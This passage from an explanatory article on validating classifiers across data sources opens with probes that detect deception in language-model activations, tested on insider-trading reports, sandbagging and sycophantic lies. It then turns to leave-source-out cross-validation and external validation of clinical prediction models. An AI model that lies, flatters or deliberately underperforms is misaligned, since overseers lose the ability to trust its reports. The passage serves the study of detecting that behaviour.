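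Rankings also get worse, though by less. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. For comparison, they ran five-fold cross-validation within each of those three datasets.

| Test data | AUC, trained on role-playing | AUC, cross-validated within the test data |
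|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column shows that the activations did contain the information, but the probe had learned a method of extracting it that worked better for role-playing than elsewhere. When Yoo and Skapars restricted the probe to a few well-chosen combinations of activations, still training it only on role-playing, the AUC rose to 0.929 on the first dataset and 0.832 on the last. However, they needed labelled examples from the new datasets to choose those combinations.

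More varied training data may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one type of true and false statement did poorly on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on every type did well on all of them. This doesn't show how well a probe would do on a type of lie it wasn't trained on.

### Holding out whole sources

Fomin's procedure is grouped cross-validation with one whole source in each fold. The researcher reports the result for each source as well as the average, then trains the final classifier on all the sources. Medical researchers have long used this procedure, usually with a hospital or a clinical trial as the held-out group.

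Researchers call this leave-one-site-out or leave-source-out cross-validation. Many medical statisticians call it internal–external cross-validation, because the held-out site is external to the classifier's training data but internal to the study. It estimates performance at a new site that resembles the ones in the dataset, whereas random folds estimate performance on new patients from the existing sites. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones estimates how well a classifier will perform at the same sites in the future, which is a weaker test than applying it to a different population.

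Leinonen and colleagues measured how much the choice of folds matters, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set one source aside and estimated the AUC by cross-validation on the other four, once with four random folds and once with each source as a fold. They then trained on all four sources and compared both estimates with the AUC on the fifth. The table gives the results over all five choices of test source, in AUC points.

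| Algorithm | Average error, random folds | Average error, source as fold | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, source as fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | +11.2 | −0.6 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| Transformer neural network | +4.0 | −3.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Logistic regression | +4.7 | +0.1 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Boosted trees | +6.8 | +0.4 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

(The typical error is the root mean square, which includes both bias and scatter.)

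Random folds overestimated accuracy for every algorithm, although their results varied little from fold to fold. Holding out sources gave results that varied more but were close to correct on average, so, as with leakage, the more consistent results gave the worse estimate.

The larger variation is informative, because it shows how much performance differs between sites. It is also why the method needs several sources. If the results from S sites have a standard deviation of s, then a rough 95 per cent range for the next site is

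mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/S),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. This treats the sites as a random sample with roughly normal results. With s = 5 points, the range is ±11 points for 14 sites, ±15 for five and ±25 for three. With two sites it is ±78, which is no information at all. Adding patients at the same sites makes each result more precise but doesn't add sites.

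Testing on held-out sources can also show that a model has learned little that applies beyond its own data. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from five clinical trials to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks of treatment. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.50 for guessing, averaged 0.72 on the training data and 0.60 in ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. It was 0.54 both when they applied a model from one trial to another and when they trained on four trials and tested on the fifth.

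Selection bias may explain part of the fall from 0.60, since Chekroud and colleagues had used the same folds to choose among 400 combinations of settings. But even with a hundred classifiers fitted per trial, they could not tell from cross-validation how little of the accuracy would carry over to the next trial.

### Why one external test can mislead

One external dataset comes from only one of the many places where someone might use the classifier, which weakens the case for requiring an external test in every paper.

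de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, show how much depends on the draw. They had data on 11,931 patients from 14 studies of bleeding around the brain, and a model that predicts how well a patient will recover. They left out each study in turn, fitted the model on the other 13, and treated each result as if it were the only external validation anyone had done.

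The AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, with a pooled average of 0.74, compared with 0.77 in internal validation. A team with only the best of these datasets would have reported that the model did better on new patients than on those used to develop it, while a team with only the worst would have called it useless. Small samples explain only some of this spread. One study had 60 patients and an interval from 0.59 to 0.91, but the study with the AUC of 0.52 had 327 patients and an interval with an upper limit of 0.59. de Winkel and colleagues attribute 92 per cent of the variability to real differences between the studies, such as the share of patients who arrived in a severe condition, which ranged from 0 to 78 per cent.

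Many external tests are also too small to be conclusive. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, 46 per cent of the external validations in one review had fewer than 100 such cases. The ileus study had 71, and the Indiana X-rays had 39.

Even a good external result can come from a shortcut, if the shortcut also works on the external data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts, because the networks could still identify a patient's sex and position in the image, and either could be linked to the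 diagnosis at the new hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease.

Some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls this policy outdated and warns that it encourages "meaningless and misleading" tests, including random splits presented as external validation. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* reviewed 80 studies on antibiotic resistance and found that seven described a random split of one dataset as "external validation" or "independent". Van Calster and colleagues add that the requirement may lead researchers to report only the setting where the model did well.

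An immediate external test may not be necessary if the original dataset is large and represents the people the model is for, and the internal validation was sound. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model on a hospital's own patients before the hospital starts using it, then continuing to monitor it because those patients will change.
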